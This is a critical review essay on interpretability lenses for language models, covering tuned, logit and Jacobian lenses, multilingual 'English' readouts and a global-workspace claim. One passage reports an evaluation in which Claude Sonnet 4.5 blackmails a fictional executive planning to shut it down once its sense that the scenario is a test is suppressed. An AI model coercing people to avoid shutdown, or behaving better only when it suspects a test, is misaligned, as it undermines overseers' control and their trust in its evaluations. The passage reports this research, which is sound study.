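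Gupta and colleagues recognised that the lens might be responsible and ran several checks. In one, they averaged each token's probability over many texts and found that the tuned lens's averages matched the final layer's. They concluded that the lens does not inflate frequent tokens. But training the lens pushes these averages to match, and a lens that always output $\bar p$ would pass this check perfectly. In the table above, "the" has an average probability of 0.30 under both the lens and the model, yet it is always the lens's top token and never the model's.

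They also argue that an artefact of training would appear at every layer, because every layer's map is trained with the same loss, whereas frequent tokens dominate only the early layers. This argument would rule out an artefact that affected all activations equally, but not the default to the average, which is strongest where activations contain least information about the output and so should also fade with depth.

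In their most direct check, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the influence of "the" on the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. This makes it unlikely that frequent tokens rank first only because they account for most of the lens's training updates.

Whether it also tests the default to the average depends on how the cut works. If it skips most positions where "the" comes next, the model still gives "the" some probability at the remaining positions, and averaging over those can keep "the" near the top. If it instead shrinks the loss term for "the" at every position, the loss-minimising output would give "the" about a thousandth of its usual weight, even for an activation that clearly encodes it. If "the" still ranked near the top, that would mean training had stopped far from the minimum. Neither version can show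 whether a guess was in the activation or came from the lens.

The first-layer readouts probably vary somewhat with the input. They agreed with the model's final prediction about 20% of the time. A lens that always output the same token would agree only as often as the model predicts that token, and the ten most frequent tokens average about 3% of final predictions each. The current token alone could explain the observed agreement, since "of" is often followed by "the". The results therefore support the claim that a linear map can extract little about the final prediction from the earliest activations beyond common words and common pairs. This is narrower than the claim that the model makes an early guess and refines it.

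The same default complicates another of their findings, that easy words need fewer layers. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. A lens that defaults to common words will match the model's final choice in early layers whenever that choice is a common word. In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Here too, a lens can learn from the current token alone that "City" often follows "York".

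Gupta and colleagues ran one experiment that does not rely on the lens. They gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question with options A to D. At the answer position, they replaced one layer's activation with the same layer's activation from a different task, where the options were "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they replaced the activation in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in a later one. In three of the four models tested, this switch came near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options on top. In the fourth, Llama 3 8B, the lens ranked them on top only after the switch. The experiment is good evidence that models determine the form of an answer partway through the network, but it does not test whether the first layers predict "the".

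### Skipping the intermediate steps

A lens trained to match the final output can also hide the steps that lead to it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a question whose answer, "red", depended on first identifying Mars. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper part of the network. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through, with "Mars" only at lower ranks in some layers.

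The loss encourages this even if the activation contains both words. If the model is certain to output "red", a lens that splits its probability equally between "Mars" and "red" has a loss one bit higher than a lens that puts all of it on "red". Barez and colleagues describe both lenses as primarily estimating the next token, which is the tuned lens's training objective.

An early "red" also doesn't show that the model has already found the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the tuned lens detects what kind of word is coming and outputs the most likely word of that kind. A question about Neptune would be a simple test of this. If "red" appeared at the same depth, the lens would be filling in a typical colour.

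Gurnee and colleagues also tested six families of prompts, each with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. They counted how often each lens ranked that step near the top at any layer. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens, and it recovered almost nothing on two of the families, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. The Jacobian lens, which they invented, did best, and their choice of prompts puts any lens that predicts the output at a disadvantage. But that disadvantage matters to someone who wants to use the tuned lens to follow a model's reasoning.

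### At which layer does an answer appear?

Researchers often use a lens to estimate how deep in the network a model reaches its answer, but changing the lens can reverse the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by the layer after which Pythia 12B's top prediction stopped changing. They compared this with how late in training the model settled on its answer. If hard questions take more layers and more training, the two measures should rise together. On a test of recognising paraphrased questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

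Two lenses sometimes differ on the layer where an answer becomes readable without changing the conclusion. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B had to name the capital of the country where a landmark is located. At the question mark, "Canberra" ranked first from layer 25 of 34 under the Jacobian lens and from layer 27 under the logit lens. Under both lenses, the answer was readable before the model had written any of its reasoning, which was the point of the example.

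*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) presents a similar gap as a finding about TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The researchers gave the model data that followed simple rules such as $z = \alpha x + \beta y$ or $z = ab + c$. Linear probes could recover the answer $z$ from layer 5, but the logit lens, which in this model decodes to a number instead of a word, reached the right value only around layers 7 to 8. The researchers suggest that TabPFN computes the answer early and then uses several more layers to convert it into the output format, and they call this a degree of inefficiency.

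Their other results allow a different explanation, because linear probes at the answer position could also recover $a$, $b$, $c$ and the product $ab$ by layer 5. A linear probe for $z$ could therefore add $ab$ and $c$ at layer 5, even if the model did not add them until layer 7. When the rule is $z = \alpha x + \beta y$ with fixed coefficients, a linear probe can compute $z$ from the inputs alone. The logit lens can make the opposite error and miss an answer that the model holds in coordinates the lens does not read. The two readouts together therefore do not show that any layers are wasted.

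A much larger gap appeared in a language model that had been given images. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters and 78 layers. They trained only a small adapter between the two, which turns each image patch into a vector that takes the place of a token. They wanted to know whether the encoder and adapter already recognise objects or the language model does most of the recognising.

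One experiment compared the scores for "dog" and "grass" at each patch of photographs of a dog on grass. With the logit lens, "grass" scored higher on every patch in the early layers, and "dog" began to score higher on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. This suggests that the language model gradually recognizes what is in the image. With the Jacobian lens, "dog" scored higher on the dog's patches by layer 12, while "grass" still scored higher on the grass.

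Lee and colleagues compared "dog" with "cat" on six images of each animal to see how much the choice of words affected the result. Under the logit lens, "dog" scored higher than "cat" on the cat images until about layer 45. This can happen because the comparison depends only on $(u_{\text{dog}} - u_{\text{cat}}) \cdot h$, where $u$ is a word's unembedding row and $h$ is the image vector. If all the image vectors share a component that points along $u_{\text{dog}} - u_{\text{cat}}$, "dog" can score higher on any picture. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted how often "dog" scored higher on cat images from how often it did on dog images. After the correction, the logit lens's separation of the two animals was weak and unstable until about layer 50, while the Jacobian lens separated them from the first layer onward.

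The adapter's output barely resembled the model's token embeddings. For each image vector the adapter produced, Lee and colleagues found the highest cosine similarity with any token in the embedding matrix. The average was 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors. This helps explain why the logit lens did so badly in the early layers.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the adapter already delivers the concepts, and that the language model translates them into its vocabulary. A linear probe on the adapter's output distinguished objects from background with a score of 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the later layers together added at most 0.03. But telling a dog from grass is easier than telling a dog from a cat, so the evidence about categories comes mainly from the Jacobian lens and an intervention. When the researchers added the Jacobian lens's "cat" direction to the image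 vectors of dogs, "cat" scored higher than "dog" in the model's answer in at least 22 of 24 cases. Adding the unembedding row for "cat" at the same strength changed the answer in at most one case.

The Jacobian lens was not the better readout in every model. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three smaller Qwen3 models with similar adapters, the Jacobian lens separated dogs from cats only weakly, and the logit lens did better in the late layers. All of these models could answer questions about the images correctly, so answer accuracy could not be used to decide which lens to trust.

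## Do multilingual models think in English, or does the readout say so?

When a model trained mostly on English processes a prompt in Chinese or French, vocabulary lenses often show English words in its middle layers. These readings fit several explanations. A popular one is that the model translates the prompt into English, finds the answer and translates it back. A 2023 news report, for example, described a machine that "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian".

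### English words in the middle of Llama-2

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English. Only 0.13% was Chinese, but that was still 2.6 billion tokens.

Many tokens belong to several languages ("an" is a word in English, French and German), so the researchers built fixed lists of words whose language was clear. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, and found 139. They then translated the list into German, French and Russian, and dropped any word, such as the French "photographier", that began with the same token as its English counterpart.

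Every prompt had one obvious next word. Each translation prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word for the model to translate, such as "fleur", which should produce 花 (flower). The other tasks were to repeat a word and to fill the gap in a short definition. The researchers applied the logit lens to every layer at the last token of each prompt and recorded the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation.

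In the 80-layer version of Llama-2, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers, where the lens spread its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. In layers 41 to 70, the probability was concentrated on a few tokens, and the English word was well ahead of the Chinese one. The Chinese word became the more probable of the two in the last ten layers. The order was the same in the smaller versions, in Mistral-7B and in the other languages. The main exception was the task of repeating Chinese words, where the Chinese word rose alongside the English one. In the translation task, the word in the input language had no probability at any layer, so the lens was not just showing every available translation.

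Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because a lens trained to match the final Chinese output could hide an intermediate step in English. A later comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* supports this choice. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both showed "big" or "large" before the Chinese answer, while the tuned lens ranked "big" below the predicted output.

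### Concepts that lie closer to English

The researchers drew a more careful conclusion than the news report did. They measured how closely the activations aligned with the unembedding rows, on a scale where a typical token's own row scores 100%. The activations scored about 20% until layer 70 and about 30% at the end. Most of what the middle layers held therefore had little effect on any token's score, so the lens could not show it.

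Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work in a "concept space". Because so much of the training data was English, the position of a concept such as *flower* in this space is closer to the unembedding row for "flower" than to the row for 花. The last layers then convert the concept into a word of the required language. On this account, English is a semantic pivot, and the model need not produce an English word as an intermediate step.

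They also suspected that the tokenizer contributes to the effect. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words, and Chinese had the weakest English lead in the repetition task. Estonian complicates this explanation because it also overtook English in the middle layers in the same task, although only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

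### Models with other dominant languages

If the English readings come from the mix of languages in the training data, a model trained on a different mix should give different readings. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 13-billion-parameter models on 166 words. Llama-2 was trained on almost no Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

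When the answer was a Japanese word, Llama-2's middle layers decoded to English and Swallow's to a mixture of English and Japanese. LLM-jp's decoded mostly to Japanese, with almost no English when the model repeated words or filled in blanks. In LLM-jp's middle layers, Japanese was more probable than English when the model had to produce Chinese, but English was more probable when it had to produce French.

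This is good evidence against a universal preference for English, but the models compared also differ in their readouts. Each has its own unembedding matrix, and LLM-jp's vocabulary has about 97,000 tokens, while Llama-2's has 32,000. Zhong and colleagues scored a word by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, which tends to lower the scores of words that a vocabulary splits into many pieces. A vocabulary with more whole Japanese words could therefore raise the Japanese scores even if the computation were the same.

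They also asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month in which the Japanese school year starts. The middle layers decoded to answers that suited the culture of the latent language, and later layers moved towards the right answer. This difference in content is harder to dismiss than a difference in vocabulary. However, they asked few questions, and the early readings could reflect the most common answer in the training text.

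Later studies found English readings well beyond single-word tasks. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the logit lens to sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and found that words that carry meaning tended to appear in English first. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that Llama-3's activations are often closest to English tokens even when the input is arithmetic or computer code. An English word is more plausibly the nearest label in the vocabulary than a sign that the model translates a program into English to process it.

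### How an English word can rank first

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raised two doubts about such readings in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic had asked him to write. One is that English tokens may have longer unembedding rows, perhaps because they are more frequent. For a given angle between the row and the activation, a token's score is proportional to the length of its row. In the largest Llama-2, Wendler and colleagues found an average row length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23, about 15% of the average. Suppose the rows for "flower" and 花 are at the same angle to the activation, and 花 scores 20. If the row for "flower" is 15% longer, "flower" scores 23, which makes it about 20 times as probable.

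The length of a word's unembedding row multiplies its score by the same factor whatever the prompt is about. Row length can therefore only affect the ranking among words that already match the activation, and cannot explain why the lens shows "flower" instead of "table". Ranking tokens by cosine instead of inner product would remove the effect of row length.

Nanda also doubts the finding because translations probably have similar rows that differ mainly by a vector for the language. Take a simplified space with one axis for the concept and one for the language, in which "flower" is (1, 1) and 花 is (1, −1). The activation (10, 2) gives them scores of 12 and 8. If no other word competes, "flower" gets 98% of the probability, so the readout looks almost entirely English even though the language axis accounts for only 4% of the activation's squared length.

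The simplified case also shows how Wendler and colleagues' concept space could produce their results. A slight lean towards English in the activation is enough for the English word to dominate, and a small change in the last layers reverses the ranking. Zhong and colleagues similarly report that the switch from the latent language to the target language changed only a small share of the dimensions in their models.

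### The same activation read in two languages

To test whether the language comes from the activation or the readout, one can keep the activation fixed and change only the readout. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Readout Prism* with the Jacobian lens, which relies on averages over a chosen collection of text. They fitted one lens on English web text and another on Chinese web text, then applied both to the same activations.

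In one prompt, He and colleagues state in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing and ask for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the lens fitted on English gave "London" and the lens fitted on Chinese gave 伦敦, the Chinese name for London. They call this dependence on the fitting text "corpus conditionality".

They measured how often two lenses had different top tokens on 80 prompts (90 for English and German), at four layers of Qwen3.5-9B (21, 24, 26 and 29) and four of Ministral-3-8B (22, 26, 28 and 31). The table gives the results for lenses fitted on 100 texts each. The ridge lens, a relative of the tuned lens, uses regression to map a layer to the output.

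| Lenses compared | First layer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: English and Chinese Jacobian | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen: English and German Jacobian | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen: English and Chinese ridge | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen: English Jacobian and English ridge | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| Ministral: English and Chinese Jacobian | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
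| Ministral: two English Jacobian | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral: two Chinese Jacobian | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The last two rows compare lenses fitted on separate samples of the same language. These lenses rarely disagreed, so on Ministral the choice of language had a far larger effect than the choice of texts within it. A second English and Chinese pair also disagreed on every prompt at layer 22. He and colleagues had no same-language baseline for Qwen, but the rates were similar when they used a larger sample of 300 texts per lens. The English and German lenses then disagreed on 87% of prompts at layer 21. The two languages share a script, and the researchers had excluded cognates, so the result isn't explained by a change of alphabet or by similar spellings.

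Some of the disagreement is unrelated to language. Even when both were fitted on English, the Jacobian and ridge lenses had different top tokens on 92% of prompts at Qwen's layer 21. He and colleagues therefore also checked which script each lens produced most often across the layers. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script was Latin for the lens fitted on English and Chinese for the lens fitted on Chinese. This split was less common with 300 texts, and it did not appear on control prompts whose expected tokens were the same in both languages.

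The split may come from how the Jacobian lens works. In Chinese text, the later layers usually turn concepts into Chinese words, so a concept's average effect on the output will favour Chinese, and likewise for English. The fitted lens would then include part of the conversion into Chinese or English that the model performs only in later layers.

This result does not explain the English words that the logit lens finds in Llama-2, because that lens is not fitted on any text. It is more relevant to the readings from Claude, which came from a Jacobian lens fitted on text resembling the model's training data. Gurnee and colleagues describe checking how much of that text to use and which tokens to include, but these checks do not show how much the language of the text matters.

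### Features shared by different words

"London" and 伦敦 are different tokens with the same meaning, so counting different top tokens can overstate how far two lenses disagree. He and colleagues needed a way to compare the readings that did not depend on whole tokens. Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations. It writes the row for token $v$ as

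$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row, each $d_i$ is a feature direction available to every token, $z_{v,i}$ is how much of that feature the row contains, and $r_v$ is what the method fails to reconstruct. Each row uses at most 128 or 256 features, depending on the dictionary. Taking the inner product with $\tilde h$, the activation after the lens has transformed it, splits the token's score in the same way:

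$$w_v\cdot\tilde h = \mu\cdot\tilde h + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(d_i\cdot\tilde h) + r_v\cdot\tilde h.$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the score. For example, the token "bug" has a single row, but software features contribute more to its score after a prompt about programming, and insect features after a prompt about insects. Across six models, the features alone predicted both which of two tokens scored higher and the size of the gap, to within 50%, in 72% to 81% of comparisons. The best simpler method for each model did so in 58% to 67%.

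He and colleagues then identified each lens's dominant feature, the one that contributed most to its top token. "London" and 伦敦 had the same dominant feature. At Qwen's layer 26, the English and German lenses had the same dominant feature on 81% of prompts, although their top tokens differed on 50%. Even if the dominant features matched every time the top tokens did, at least 31% of prompts must have had different top tokens but the same dominant feature. That is more than 60% of the prompts where the top tokens differed.

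The lenses shared a dominant feature much less often in the earliest layers tested, where their top tokens also differed most. At Qwen's layer 21, the English and Chinese lenses shared one on only 26% of prompts. At Ministral's layer 22, where their top tokens never matched, they shared one on about 44%. Across layers, when their top tokens differed, the two lenses still had the same dominant feature 44% of the time on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. In the remaining cases, their readouts may well have differed in more than language.

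The researchers also compared all the feature contributions at once. The cosine similarity was about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 between two Ministral lenses fitted on the same language and less than 0.10 between different concepts. The two readings therefore shared much of their content, but the fitting language changed how much each feature contributed.

These features also depend on how the dictionary was trained, so they are not a neutral standard. Training gave extra weight to tokens that the model predicts on English passages and penalised errors in the top token's score on those passages. A dictionary trained from a different random start can also divide the same score differently. The shared features are good evidence that the two lenses often pick up related content, but they do not show the format in which the model stores it.

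### Changing the English direction

To test what the model uses, Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the Chinese question about the opposite of "small", which the model normally answers with 大 (big). They swapped the activation's components along the Jacobian lens directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with its components along the directions for "long" and "longer", and the answer became 长 (long). They conclude that the model "in some sense" thinks in English. The word "Chinese" also appeared in the readings, so they conclude that the model separately represents the language it should answer in.

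The intervention is strong evidence that the model uses something along those directions, but weaker evidence that what it uses is English. In the simplified space above, replacing the English word "big" with "long" also changes the concept, which the Chinese words share, so the Chinese answer would change even if the activation had no English component. A better test would swap only the part of the directions that English and Chinese do not share.

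Gurnee and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they tested questions with an unspoken intermediate step. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 legs to 6, but this could have happened because the "spider" direction already contained some of the "8" direction. Swapping the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which made that explanation unlikely. Comparing English and Chinese directions in the same way could show whether the model uses the English one first.

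Nanda found the multilingual results only "mildly interesting" and worried that they were spurious, but he leaned towards thinking English was the model's default. He suspected that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English. His doubt about row length applies more to the top tokens than to the swap, because the swap changed the answer itself. Similar directions for translations could affect both the top tokens and the swap.

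Steering experiments give some evidence that multilingual models favor English. Schut and colleagues found that steering vectors computed from English worked better than vectors computed in the language of the input and output. If the models used separate representations for each language, vectors from the matching language should work best. But models trained mainly on English may also represent concepts more clearly when they process English text, which would give cleaner vectors for a concept that all the languages share.

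Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that some multilingual processing does not depend on these word directions. They gave Claude eight short passages and swapped the direction for the name of each passage's language with the direction for another language's name, such as "Spanish" with "French". In that example, when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, so its presence did not indicate whether the task depended on it. The swap affected only the language's name, so the experiment does not show whether the content of the Spanish text passed through directions close to English words.

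### A shared representation with a variable lean

The best-supported version of the claim is that multilingual models represent much of a word's meaning in a form that several languages share, and that later layers convert it into the output language. Both the interventions and work with a different kind of readout support this. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that reconstruct the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers. It found shared representations even in models where neither English nor any other language was dominant. A small set of features in the late layers largely determined the output language.

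There is also reasonable evidence that this shared form lies closer to English in models trained mainly on English, but most of it comes from token scores, so its strength is uncertain. The evidence does not establish the stronger claim that these models translate a prompt into English words and reason with those. He and colleagues could change the apparent language of an activation in Qwen and Ministral by fitting the lens on different text.

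## Does the Jacobian lens find a workspace, or what it was built to find?

Gurnee and colleagues use the Jacobian lens, which He and colleagues refitted in Chinese, to support a much larger claim than one about English. Their July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argues that Claude has a small set of word-like representations that it can report, hold in mind and reason with, while most of its processing takes place outside them. The paper compares this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists posit in the human brain. But the lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model later says, so it would be no surprise if those directions mattered for what it says.

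### An average effect on later words

Suppose we change the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and at later ones. For a small enough change, the response is proportional to it, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over starting positions $t$, over the same and all later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

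$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix and then decodes it as the logit lens does:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Putting the identity matrix in place of $J_\ell$ gives back the logit lens. (In practice, the researchers measured the effect one layer before the end, which gave slightly cleaner readouts.)

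The average keeps the effects that most contexts share. If pushing the activation along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one passage and by 1 in another, the average is 2. If it raises the score by 3 in one passage and lowers it by 3 in the other, the average is 0, even though the direction affected the score both times. Gurnee and colleagues average because they want to know which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce in general.

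Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ gives one token a direction at layer $\ell$, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, and the vectors typically span the whole space, so a weighted sum of enough of them could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit each sum to a few vectors, usually at most 25, and allow only positive weights. The J-space is the set of points that such sums can reach. An activation's J-space part is the closest point in that set, and its remainder is the difference between the two. The researchers call the limit on the number of vectors "somewhat arbitrary" and vary it between experiments.

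### The workspace claim

In global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run in parallel and mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read from. Gurnee and colleagues looked for five matching properties in Claude. The model should be able to report what is in the workspace, put things there on request, reason with them, and use the same item in different tasks, while routine processing should bypass the workspace.

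The Jacobian lens paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. It acknowledges that the brain's workspace depends on feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers.

### Tests of verbal report

In the first experiments, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, or an item from one of 13 other categories, and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". They replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" vector with one of equal size along the "Rugby" vector, and the model answered "Rugby". The lens defines each word's vector so that adding a small amount of it to the activation raises that word's score on average. The swap shows that a large change can have the same effect in a particular context, which is a useful check on the method but little evidence of a workspace.

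To test whether the J-space has a special role, they made concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder, and repeated the swaps with every change rescaled to the same length.

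| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | New word in the top five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | not applicable | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | about 93% | 5% |

Variance is proportional to squared length, so a part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length. Rescaling the two parts to equal length therefore enlarged the J-space part about fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison shows which part has more effect per unit of length, but not which contributes more in a normal run. Suppose one unit of the J-space part raises a word's score by 4 points and one unit of the remainder raises it by 1. At equal lengths, the J-space part looks four times as important, but at their natural lengths the two parts contribute about equally.

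A simple linear readout would also produce a gap like this. If a word's score were the inner product of the activation and a fixed vector, the part of the activation along that vector would have all the effect, even if that part were small. The fitting procedure leaves a remainder nearly at right angles to the 16 J-lens vectors it selects. If the vector for the concept's own word is among them, the remainder should have almost no average first-order effect on that word's score. The 5% figure still shows that the remainder didn't strongly affect the answer in some other way in these prompts.

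A second experiment partly answers the worry about length. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the "lightning" vector while the model read the question, it reported lightning. The J-space parts of concept vectors worked nearly as well as the J-lens vectors, while the remainders produced few reports even at several times the strength. Length probably doesn't explain this gap, since a remainder is naturally only about four times as long as the J-space part. The model also didn't write "lightning" until its answer had to name the thought, and the definition of the lens doesn't imply this delay.

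The remainder's small effect might have come from later layers recognising the concept and writing it back into the J-space. To test this, the researchers swapped the remainders while holding the relevant J-lens components at their original values at every layer and position. The effect fell from 5% to zero. This shows that the effect passed through those components at some point, but not that it passed through a workspace. In the last layers, a word's J-lens vector is almost the same as its unembedding row, so holding that component fixed nearly fixes the word's score. This would have blocked any route to saying the word, including one that bypassed the middle layers. Holding the components fixed only in the middle layers would be a better test.

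A similar problem affects an experiment on blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the prompt. Removing the directions for these and similar words raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda points out that the intervention may simply stop the model from writing such words, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it did not mention a test.

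### Steps that the model never says

Better evidence comes from words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens's definition links the "spider" vector to saying "spider". Swapping "spider" for "ant" suggests that later layers also use this direction to work out how many legs the animal has, which the definition doesn't imply. On 50 questions with an unspoken step, replacing that step with another produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

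Nanda considered whether the model might take only one step. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities, without first identifying France. Swapping "France" would then work because it also changes the Frenchness in "Paris", and swapping the answer directly should work about equally well at the same depth. But in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so Nanda thinks the one-step explanation is unlikely for that model.

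Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test with directions made without the lens. For each unspoken intermediate step, such as China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all steps. The J-space part of these directions held roughly 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they held the J-space components for the intermediate step fixed, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. This check is more informative here than it was for verbal report, because fixing "China" does not directly fix the score of "Beijing". However, some of the other words in the J-space part may still have been close to the answer.

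In the rhyming experiment, swapping a word affected more than that word's own score. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light". The swap didn't alter the vector for "morning", yet "morning" replaced "coming", which suggests that the model was using the planned rhyme to choose the words before it.

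In one example, Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the lens's rankings, 21 reached the top at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. All three had been rising since the early middle layers, so the order shows when each reached the top rather than when it first appeared. Still, the lens's definition does not favour this order, which matches the steps of the calculation.

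Gurnee and colleagues also intervened using vectors computed from differences between average activations, without a Jacobian. These vectors worked in the same bands of layers. Nanda considers this significant corroboration, since an artifact specific to the lens would be unlikely to appear with the other method too.

The evidence that many operations can read the same representation is weaker. The researchers swapped one item's J-lens vector for another's, such as "France" for "China", in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, whose J-lens vectors were only weakly present before the swap. The model may process small numbers outside the workspace,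 or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

Another experiment tested whether routine processing bypasses the J-space. Claude read a passage with lines of about the same length. When it continued the passage, it broke its lines in the right place, but the lens showed no numbers, and swapping the number vectors made no difference. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore used the line length in both tasks, but the length was available in a word-like form only when the researchers asked for it.

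Removing much of the J-space at once had a similarly selective effect. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position in a range of layers, except directions for words the model was about to output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. These results support a role for the J-space in unspoken reasoning, but they do not show that all of these tasks use one shared store.

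### Is reportability built into the measure?

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the consciousness researcher Erik Hoel (2026) argues that the project is circular. The Jacobian measures how much a small change inside the network shifts its output, which Hoel regards as a measure of reportability. Gurnee and colleagues then drop the parts of global workspace theory that a transformer cannot satisfy, such as feedback loops, and keep those that naturally accompany reportability. If a theory equates consciousness with reportable information and researchers test it through reports, the prediction and the evidence come from the same source, so they can never disagree. As support, Hoel cites Gurnee and colleagues' remark that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of output, captures much of the same structure.

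The objection is persuasive for the tests of verbal report. It is weaker for the tests of unspoken steps, because a network could have a direction for saying "spider" that no later layer used to count legs. Hoel asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning, but the line-length experiment shows that information can affect the output without being available in the J-space. The experiments could therefore have found no link between reportability and internal reasoning. The swaps cannot show whether such a link deserves the name "workspace" or has anything to do with consciousness.

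Hoel's second objection concerns where the workspace ends. Gurnee and colleagues place it between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, with a "sensory" stage before it and a "motor" stage after it. A pure measure of reportability should include the last layers, so this boundary is one of the few ways the workspace claim goes beyond reportability. But the researchers ended the workspace where the readouts began to show the next token, and they concede that this choice was "somewhat post-hoc". Barez and colleagues describe the same change in the last layers as a limitation of the lens. The claim that the workspace holds something other than the imminent output therefore depends partly on excluding the layers where the readouts show that output.

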